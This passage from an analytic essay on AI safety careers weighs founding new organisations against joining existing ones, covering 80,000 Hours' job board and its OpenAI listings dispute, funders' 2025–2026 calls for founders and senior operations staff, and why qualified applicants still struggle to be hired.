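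He didn't think rejected candidates could simply work alone, because independent research suits few people and hardly anyone with a family will take the risk. He thought the field would lose little by funding new organisations, even if more than half of them failed, since many of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing or joined teams making AI more capable. He suggested that funders offer small groups a standard starter grant, and hoped that one day at least half the graduates of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would find a job straight away.

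Hobbhahn also made a more speculative argument about growth. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people and the Apollo programme 400,000. If making AI safe is about as hard, a field of 100 to 500 people has to grow about a thousandfold, which means tenfold every five years if AI transforms the world around 2040. Hobbhahn expected that transformation by 2033 or earlier and wanted most of the growth to happen before it, so he preferred tenfold growth every two years. He doubted a handful of organisations could manage that. But Apollo's headcount is weak evidence of how many researchers could work usefully on AI safety, because nobody can yet describe what a solution would be.

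In the objection most relevant to founding versus joining, Ben West guessed that most people able to found an organisation could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one, and would probably do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that existing organisations were hiring too slowly to give them a team, and might not want their research plans. West asked why a new organisation would grow faster. If organisations of every size grow at about the same percentage rate, one with 100 staff adds ten people by growing 10%, while one with five has to triple in size to add as many. This is a good reason to join an existing organisation only if it is still growing.

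In a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, one reader said organisations might stop growing because larger ones are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and because one team's mistake can damage the reputation of the others. Another commenter preferred new teams inside existing organisations, since each additional independent organisation could leak dangerous information, accidentally make AI more capable or come into conflict with the rest.

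New founders would not necessarily find it easy to get a grant either, according to Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who mainly funded technical safety research. She commented that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that her team was too small to consider every plausible proposal, and that funding new organisations, especially those with young founders, often led to complications. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to train or change careers. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, expected that even with twice the money, the fund would support more independent researchers before most new organisations.

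So Hobbhahn's evidence that good candidates were going to waste didn't show that most of them should become founders, and he agreed that most people shouldn't. AI safety was also still short of grantmakers, a problem EA Forum users had complained about in 2019.

### Jobs at the labs

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, had far more money than any new nonprofit. 80,000 Hours listed some of their vacancies on its job board and referred readers to a career review on whether to work for them. 80,000 Hours argued that top labs were successful, fast-growing organisations where people could learn to get things done, make useful contacts and add a respected name to their CV. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that a lab job could be the best next step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason it listed such jobs.

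That is an argument for taking a job now to do more good later. A safety researcher or security specialist may also do good in the job itself, by making a model safer or harder to steal. For someone in another role, the later benefit has to outweigh any harm from helping the lab build powerful AI sooner. Saying that the lab would have hired somebody else doesn't justify that harm, and Todd had rejected that excuse for harmful work in 2015.

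Critics objected that the board was helping companies that were making AI more dangerous. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an EA Forum post, complained that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic under AI safety, although some looked like lobbying or engineering support. The post argued that OpenAI's push to build ever larger models had led Google and others to compete with it, and that 80,000 Hours did not warn applicants about OpenAI's record. After FTX, Todd himself had become warier of plans that rely on people in influential positions, including at AI labs, making the right decision at a crucial moment, though he didn't rule such plans out.

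The dispute peaked in 2024. In May, the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI left, and journalists revealed that the company had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. On 3 July, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the company was manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritise serious safety work. Raemon accepted that a job there might make sense for some individuals, but thought EA organisations should not actively help OpenAI recruit. Raemon also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but found that case less clear.

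Conor Barnes, who managed the job board, agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative and that he had lost confidence in its commitment to safety. But he did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer. The board was meant to help people find work on the most pressing problems, or work that would prepare them for it, and this sometimes meant listing jobs at organisations whose missions he disagreed with. Since the news stories, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He still thought it was good for the world to have talented people in those jobs.

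One commenter, who organised AI safety groups, answered that a listing looks like an endorsement whatever the board's staff intend, and that people who trusted 80,000 Hours would conclude that OpenAI was a good place to work. The commenter was considering a boycott until the board carried warnings. Another pointed out that Barnes had left out Hilton's argument from five months earlier for some lab jobs unrelated to safety. 80,000 Hours had in effect stopped applying that argument to OpenAI.

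The two sides were partly answering different questions. Barnes was considering whether a particular person could do good in a particular job, while Raemon was considering what the movement gave OpenAI by advertising its jobs. Removing the listings would not have stopped OpenAI from filling the jobs, though it might have left the company with fewer applicants who cared about catastrophic risks. A prominent warning would have addressed some of the objections without that drawback.

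80,000 Hours made its note beside the OpenAI listings somewhat more cautious. In early July, the note read "We recommend specific positions" and linked to considerations about working at a leading AI company. About a month later, Barnes reported that it now read "We post specific opportunities" and directed readers to concerns about doing harm by working at such a company.

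## Calls for both founders and senior staff in AI safety, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to devote its new work to helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. According to *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), staff chose this focus because they thought that AI companies might well build AGI by 2030, that people could still influence the laws and norms that would govern it, and that 80,000 Hours could bring more people into a neglected field.

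The plan was mostly about joining organisations rather than founding them. 80,000 Hours wanted to expand its headhunting, approach promising people about particular jobs, and draw more attention to AI vacancies on its job board. It also hoped to identify gaps in the field, but the new projects it suggested would take over work it was giving up, such as career advice on nuclear security. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) again described its task as explaining how to work on AI and helping people get into roles.

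Short timelines are difficult for founders, who may need 5 to 10 years to get an organisation going. Some time after January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" in the announcement to "within the next decade". It now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. On those estimates, an organisation founded in 2026 might be ready only shortly before AGI arrives, or too late, while an established one could use a good new employee within months. 80,000 Hours did not make this argument for joining, and some funders took short timelines as a reason to start new organisations quickly.

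### The people employers could not find

In 2025, Todd and Barnes, the job board's manager, surveyed 38 people who ran leading AI safety organisations. They asked whom the organisations planned to hire in the coming years, how applicants could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), published that September, employers struggled to find excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

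Several respondents said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a short course or fellowship to be ready for a job outside technical research. Barnes found this encouraging and told readers they didn't need ten years' experience or a niche skill. But he gives no counts in his summary, so it's unclear how many leaders mentioned chiefs of staff, for example. The survey also couldn't show whether the field needed founders, since its questions were about the people employers wanted to hire.

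*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a January 2026 article by 80,000 Hours, drew on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS. Kidd had the impression that technical AI safety lacked founders, executives and research managers, which matched what 80,000 Hours had heard from other leaders. According to the article, there was plenty of money for new organisations, especially companies working on security or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). Someone who had managed and grown a team of more than 30 people could also make a big difference at an existing organisation, even without much direct experience of AI.

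80,000 Hours had its own reason to welcome founders, because new organisations create jobs that it can advertise. But these organisations also compete for the executives and research managers whom existing ones can't find. The article didn't discuss this, or whether someone who could do either should found an organisation or join one.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It reported in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore hired people who could work almost unaided, and relied heavily on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's reference. They also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within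 two to five years. Experienced engineers were getting more out of AI tools because they could tell when the code was bad.

These impressions came from interviews, and fewer of them concerned policy than technical research. They still help explain why those working in the field could keep asking for more people when it already had plenty of applicants.

### A broader case for founding

80,000 Hours also revised its founder review, which still covers all causes. In the version updated in August 2025, 80,000 Hours concentrated on nonprofits because they had "the greatest need right now", and mentioned companies as another route. *Founding new organisations*, the version online in 2026, makes a fuller argument for companies. If customers will pay for something that helps with a pressing problem, the founders can raise far more from investors than from donors, which leaves donors' money for work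 that has no customers. But investors may not care whether the company does any good, so the founders have to check that themselves.

The new version also suggests building AI tools that protect people from AI risks or help societies make decisions. 80,000 Hours argues that markets will supply most useful AI products but may neglect those whose benefits are widely shared or hard to measure. A tool that improves as AI improves would be most useful if progress is fast, which is also when the danger is greatest. This partly answers the worry about timelines, if someone can build the tool and get people to use it soon enough.

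For this kind of project, 80,000 Hours refers founders to the Safe AI Fund, Catalyze Impact and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It suggests that founders with bigger plans talk to Coefficient Giving, its own main funder.

Coefficient Giving was already looking for founders. On 1 December 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance work, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that no significant project existed for most of the activities that would make advanced AI safer. He added that funders rarely received promising applications for such work. His examples included software to stop thieves copying AI models, ways to verify international treaties on AI, and a better system for reporting incidents. Coefficient Giving had sometimes designed a project itself, found a founder and persuaded that person to accept funding, and it wanted to do this much more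 often.

The post advertised jobs at Coefficient Giving, which needed recruiters to find the founders and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* made a similar point about its other staff, saying that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but very few people could advise them. 80,000 Hours responded in 2026 with a career review of grantmaking, so taking a job at a funder was one way to get more organisations founded.

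By September 2026, the money was arriving. Coefficient Giving had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It also launched a call for founders, Project Tailwind. The terms appear in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

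| Stage | Typical grant | What the grant is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months to develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months to launch and grow an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | A new organisation with outstanding founders, or the growth of one with a strong record |

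These amounts are far larger than the standard starter grants Marius Hobbhahn asked for in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, written by the people running the scheme, said that talented people were the bottleneck and that "institutions need founders". 80,000 Hours publicised the call in the podcast episode before its *Will AI take power*, an interview with Max Nadeau, who works on technical safety at Coefficient Giving. Applicants for the smallest grants needed no preliminary results, but they did have to explain convincingly how their work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, including who would use it. Nadeau thought people who could do this were harder to find than money.

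Funders know which proposals they want and don't receive, so their evidence for a shortage of founders is better than 80,000 Hours' survey of employers. Funders know less about how many people who would have been good founders did other work instead, or what those people were achieving in that work.

### Founding compared with scaling

In August 2026 or earlier that year, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it had published a career review of senior management and operations jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* recommends these jobs to people well suited to them. It cites two surveys of AI safety employers, one by 80,000 Hours and one by an unnamed grantmaker, in which the hardest posts to fill were chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior managers. *What 3 654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an EA Forum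 analysis of three years of AI safety listings on the job board, similarly found that employers filling leadership posts usually asked for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and had little need for research skills.

80,000 Hours expects demand for these people to grow along with philanthropic funding. It knows of an AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. That would create as many jobs as founding eight organisations with five people each, but the nonprofit needs managers who have handled this kind of growth. A top candidate might have run operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100.

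Candidates also need to know about AI safety, and 80,000 Hours is firmer about this than it was in January. It reports that experienced professionals are often confused when employers reject them early for jobs that match their background. A senior manager may have to make decisions on behalf of leaders who think humanity could go extinct within ten years, and who therefore set different priorities from an ordinary charity's. Employers also want colleagues who believe in the mission, and their staff are often too busy to teach newcomers. Narrower jobs, such as setting up IT systems, require less of this knowledge.

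The review discusses founding under the possible downsides of taking a senior job. Someone who has helped an organisation grow quickly and understands AI safety may also be well suited to founding one. 80,000 Hours tells such readers to look for gaps by talking to experts, reading, and studying what grantmakers have asked for, and then to consider what they can do better than others. It doesn't say which option is usually better.

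Replaceability and opportunity cost help explain the calls for both founders and senior staff. In 2026, good chief operating officers seemed hard to replace, which favoured joining, and donors seemed to have more money than good projects to fund, which favoured founding. Both reasons applied to much the same small group of people, so their choice depends on the particular job and idea.

Coefficient Giving warns founders that an existing organisation may do a project better if the work benefits from scale, expertise, an established reputation or access to scarce resources. It tells applicants to talk to people already working on the problem before they start, and invites them to propose a new team inside an existing organisation instead. A founder who does this doesn't have to build payroll, hiring and management from scratch.

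### Moving experienced people into AI safety

In July 2026, Barnes stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on the job board. He explained in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that AI had advanced faster that year than he had expected. He thought experienced people would do considerably more good by working on AI and related risks. The board kept junior jobs in those fields because they could build career capital for later work on AI. It also kept jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security and building the EA movement, and linked to other boards for people who disagreed with him.

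Barnes expected to lose few users. Since the change of strategy in 2025, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% on a balance of the two. These figures cover only clicks, on a job board that already favoured AI, and don't measure how many users applied or could do the work.

He also argued that people's fit for a type of job usually doesn't depend on the cause, since every cause needs operations and communications staff. That is hard to reconcile with the scaling review, in which experienced operations staff lose out on jobs because they don't know enough about AI safety. A health charity's operations director may have the right skills but still need months of preparation before an AI safety organisation will consider hiring her.

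80,000 Hours also wanted some people at frontier AI companies to reconsider their jobs. Its page *What should you do next?*, which accompanies a video about OpenAI, advises staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI on their careers and warns that their influence "may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who stayed and raised concerns about the company's political activities. Jade Leung left OpenAI to join what became the UK's AI Security Institute and is now its chief technology officer. Daniel Kokotajlo left and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read *AI 2027* scenario. The page therefore supports staying, joining another organisation or founding one, depending on the person.

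Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made a more direct plea shortly before 80,000 Hours released *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) in late November. He asked all staff at AI companies to consider whether their current role was their best opportunity, and to move if it wasn't. He thought that helping to make AI more capable looked worse than before, and that there was less and less need for people who cared about safety to do purely commercial work. In 2024, Benjamin Hilton had defended even some non-safety jobs at the labs as preparation for later work. That defence is weaker if AI could take over AI research as early as 2027, as Wiblin reported many technical staff believed.

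But Wiblin also wanted more employees to speak up inside the companies, and thought their opportunity to organise was shrinking. Coefficient Giving leaned further towards founding, as it thought many people at frontier AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, but it did not estimate the value of their safety work inside the companies.

### Why strong candidates still struggled

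While 80,000 Hours was asking for more people, some readers were struggling to get hired, like the medical graduate who wrote about 20 failed applications in 2019. Ball (2025) wrote in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* that she had applied for about 25 EA-aligned jobs between January and mid-2025. Each had attracted hundreds of applicants, and one more than 1,200. Her search covered several causes, so it is weak evidence about AI safety in particular. She thought employers should try shared lists of candidates before holding expensive open rounds, and warned that the movement could look like a pyramid scheme if it kept attracting people it couldn't employ.

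Bella, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied that the board's 715 vacancies could not all have hundreds of applicants from the EA movement. Her own five hiring rounds had each drawn between 91 and 137 people. Ball answered that she was counting all applicants, and asked whether any advertised job got very few. Bella had no data on that. Barnes wrote that the problems the movement worked on were short of talent even if the movement itself wasn't, and that most useful jobs were outside EA organisations.

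He gave a fuller answer in another EA Forum thread, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. He said that applicants with excellent credentials often lacked the skills or the knowledge of AI safety that a job required, and that organisations couldn't always manage more staff. Nicolae, the original poster, replied that employers with 300 good applicants naturally choose whoever needs the least training. If the need were urgent, he would expect them to hire quickly and train people, as technology companies did during the pandemic. He also asked why, if management was the bottleneck, funders weren't paying for more middle managers and better training.

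Another commenter compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisement may be accurate, the commenter argued, but people who crossed town for nothing won't come back. The commenter wanted the restaurant to keep advertising but mention that it had only 50 portions.

Unfilled senior posts and crowded junior ones could explain much of this. Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It has 15 junior places whether 30 people apply or 300, and hiring a sixth senior researcher would create three more. The MATS interviews describe this kind of limit. A survey of EA leaders cited in Ball's thread also suggests that employers find strong senior candidates harder to replace than junior ones. The median respondent valued hiring their first choice over their second at $50,000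 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one.

Those valuations are weak evidence, partly because only seven people answered, as Ball pointed out. Another commenter noted that the gap was about a third of the job's total value, and doubted that hiring tests were reliable enough to identify the best candidate so precisely. The thread's most useful figures about vacancies came from Animal Advocacy Careers, which runs a job board for a different cause. It had to repost 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it considered most important, but only 2.5% of the rest. Some jobs can evidently stay hard to fill while others attract many applicants, but nobody in the thread had comparable figures for AI safety.

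Experienced people get rejected too, so seniority can't be the whole explanation. One commenter in the *80,000 Hours says we need more people* thread had heard from many mid-career professionals that a couple of years in EA jobs could count for more than much longer experience elsewhere. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. The scaling review confirms that many organisations prefer to train and promote their own junior staff. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a hire who could stand in for the organisation's leaders.

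Employers therefore lack people who have experience, know the field and are trusted within it. A new graduate who knows the field and an experienced manager from outside it can both be rejected for the same job. The shortage is partly due to employers' reluctance to train either of them. MATS's interviewees suggested four-week work trials and standard evaluations from mentors, which would give employers more evidence about people they don't know. The scaling review suggests part-time contracts for the same reason.

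80,000 Hours mostly helped applicants meet the employers' standards. In *How to get into AI safety in three months*, one of its former advisers wrote that many driven people could make the move in that time, and that almost everyone the adviser had seen succeed had followed the same steps. That doesn't show how many people followed the steps and failed. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) used a survey of 91 organisations to count about 181 new placements from the job board, probably an underestimate, but it also didn't give the number of applicants. It reported that the board was sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024.

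80,000 Hours' headhunting came closer to what Ball had asked for. In one quarter of 2026, it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates (80,000 Hours, 2026). It had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. When it advertised for a senior lawyer that autumn, applicants could use the same form to be considered by several AI safety organisations.

New organisations could also create jobs for rejected applicants, but they don't necessarily add supervisors to the field. When a senior researcher leaves one safety nonprofit to start another, the number of supervisors stays the same unless the first nonprofit promotes or hires a replacement. A founder from a frontier AI company's product team, or from outside AI, adds a supervisor. Such founders would do more to relieve the crowding among junior applicants, if they can gain the knowledge and trust that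 the field's employers often find missing.
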